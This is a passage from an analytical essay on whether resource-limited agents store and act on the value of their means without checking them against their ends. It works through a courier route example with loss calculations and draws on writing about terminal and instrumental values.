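Even an agent that stores a value or a route can check it against its ends before using it. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes and which failures it catches. For the courier, planning takes 5 points of effort, and the memorised route fails on 2% of days, losing 100 points each time. Using the route unchecked therefore loses 2 points a day on average. If a check takes 0.25 points, always notices a closed road and never gives a false alarm, the courier plans afresh on 2% of days. This adds 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 points, for an average total of 0.35 points a day.

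In general, if the check takes k points, triggers planning with probability q and misses a failure with probability m, the average is

k + 5q + 100m

where m counts the days on which the road is closed and the check doesn't notice.

| Method | Average points lost per day |
|---|---|
| Plan every day | 5.00 |
| Use the route unchecked | 2.00 |
| Reliable check, 0.25 points | 0.35 |
| Check at 0.25 that misses half the closures | 1.30 |
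| Check at 0.25 that notices every closure but gives a false alarm on a fifth of open days | 1.33 |
| Check at 0.25 that never notices anything | 2.25 |
| Reliable check that takes as much effort as planning | 5.10 |

The check takes 0.25 points and is worth making even if it catches only one closure in seven. A reliable check is worth making if it takes less than 1.9 points. With the reliable check, the courier recovers the 40 points spent memorising the route by the 9th use, rather than the 14th.

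If checking the route takes as much effort as planning, the courier should not check it. The courier should then use the route unchecked, as the fifth step of the argument requires, unless the average loss from failures is greater than the loss from planning.

Unchecked use is also best when failures are rare and mild, as they are for the courier who has few parcels for the near side of the bridge. Arbital also concedes that most choices do not need long-range checks. The checks belong where a choice could have large consequences far from the immediate task.

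Rare but severe failures can reverse the result even when a check catches nearly everything else. Suppose that on one day in 1,000 the check misses a problem that loses the agent 10,000 points. This adds an average loss of 10 points a day, so planning at 5 points a day is better if it would notice the problem. An agent that has never experienced such a day would have no reason to suspect that its check was inadequate.

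Some checks fail because they test the wrong thing. If the goal changed in a familiar place, the gate in Fast-TD-MPC would miss the change, and would then be equivalent to the check in the table that never detects anything. A check that protects the agent's ends has to depend on them in some way.

An agent that stores the reason for a means along with the means can drop it with very little work when the reason no longer holds. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, a person pockets the car keys to drive to a shop for chocolate, then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's chocolate. The person takes the keys out and orders a chocolate pizza. The person doesn't have to recalculate the value of keys in general, because the keys were for the car, the car was for the trip and the trip was for the chocolate, so the news makes the whole chain pointless.

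A check of this kind can show that a stored plan has stopped working, but not that a better plan has appeared. The courier's traffic report lists closed roads but not new short cuts. To find those, the courier has to plan afresh occasionally, as the agent in the hallway did one morning in five.

### What cheaper planning changes

An agent might have to store something, store a value in particular, or use what it stored without checking it. These three requirements change in different ways when planning takes less compute.

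The most robust conclusion is that the agent has to store something. If planning, checking and building the store all took a tenth of the effort, the courier would still recover the effort of memorising the route by the 9th use, because every quantity in the calculation shrinks by the same factor. Each use would save only 0.465 points instead of 4.65, so storing would matter less, and an agent that planned every day would lose little. If only planning took less effort and building the store still took 40 points, recovering them could take hundreds of uses.

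Limited compute does not always force an agent to store the value of its means. A courier can store a route, a hallway agent can store a rule, and people can acquire tendencies to act that do not depend on values. A stored value is most useful when an agent has to compare a means with something that varies, such as the effort of today's walk, or when the future is too long to search. When planning takes less compute, an agent no longer needs stored values in short problems such as the hallway, where two steps of search are enough. In chess, even very fast programs use a stored evaluation at the end of each line they search. Planning with less compute also helps an agent keep its stored values current, because it can recalculate more of them between decisions.

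Whether an agent has to use stored values unchecked depends most on how slowly it thinks. The next table varies the effort of planning and assumes that checking a stored value takes a twentieth of that effort. The failures stay the same, because a closed road delays a fast thinker as much as a slow one.

| Effort of planning | Plan every day | Use the route unchecked | Use a reliable check |
|---|---|---|---|
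| 50 | 50 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.035 |

The slowest agent does best if it never checks, and this becomes the best policy once planning takes about 29 points. When planning takes only 0.5 points, never checking is the worst policy, since even planning every day loses less. So in this example, the reason to act on the stored value of its means without consulting its ends weakens as an agent becomes more capable, while the claim about capable agents requires the opposite.

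The calculation assumes that the agent's ends are separate enough from its stored values for it to check the values against them. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor doubts that real minds divide this way. Perfect rationality takes more computation than any agent has in a complex world, so a limited agent's values need not form a tidy ranking of outcomes. She suggests that even the parts of the human brain that look like values may work like a learned value function, which mixes what evolution set in advance with what experience has added. In such a mind, it may not be clear whether wanting money is a stored estimate or an end. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* also describes people's values as a jumble in which terminal and instrumental values are hard to tell apart.

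If Taylor is right, some limited agents will treat means as ends because nothing in them distinguishes the two. This argument supports the conclusion better than the savings in computation do, because checking against the ends doesn't help an agent that can't tell which of its wants are ends. But the argument depends on how the agent was built. The person with the car keys also has limited computation and still puts the keys back when the chocolate is gone.
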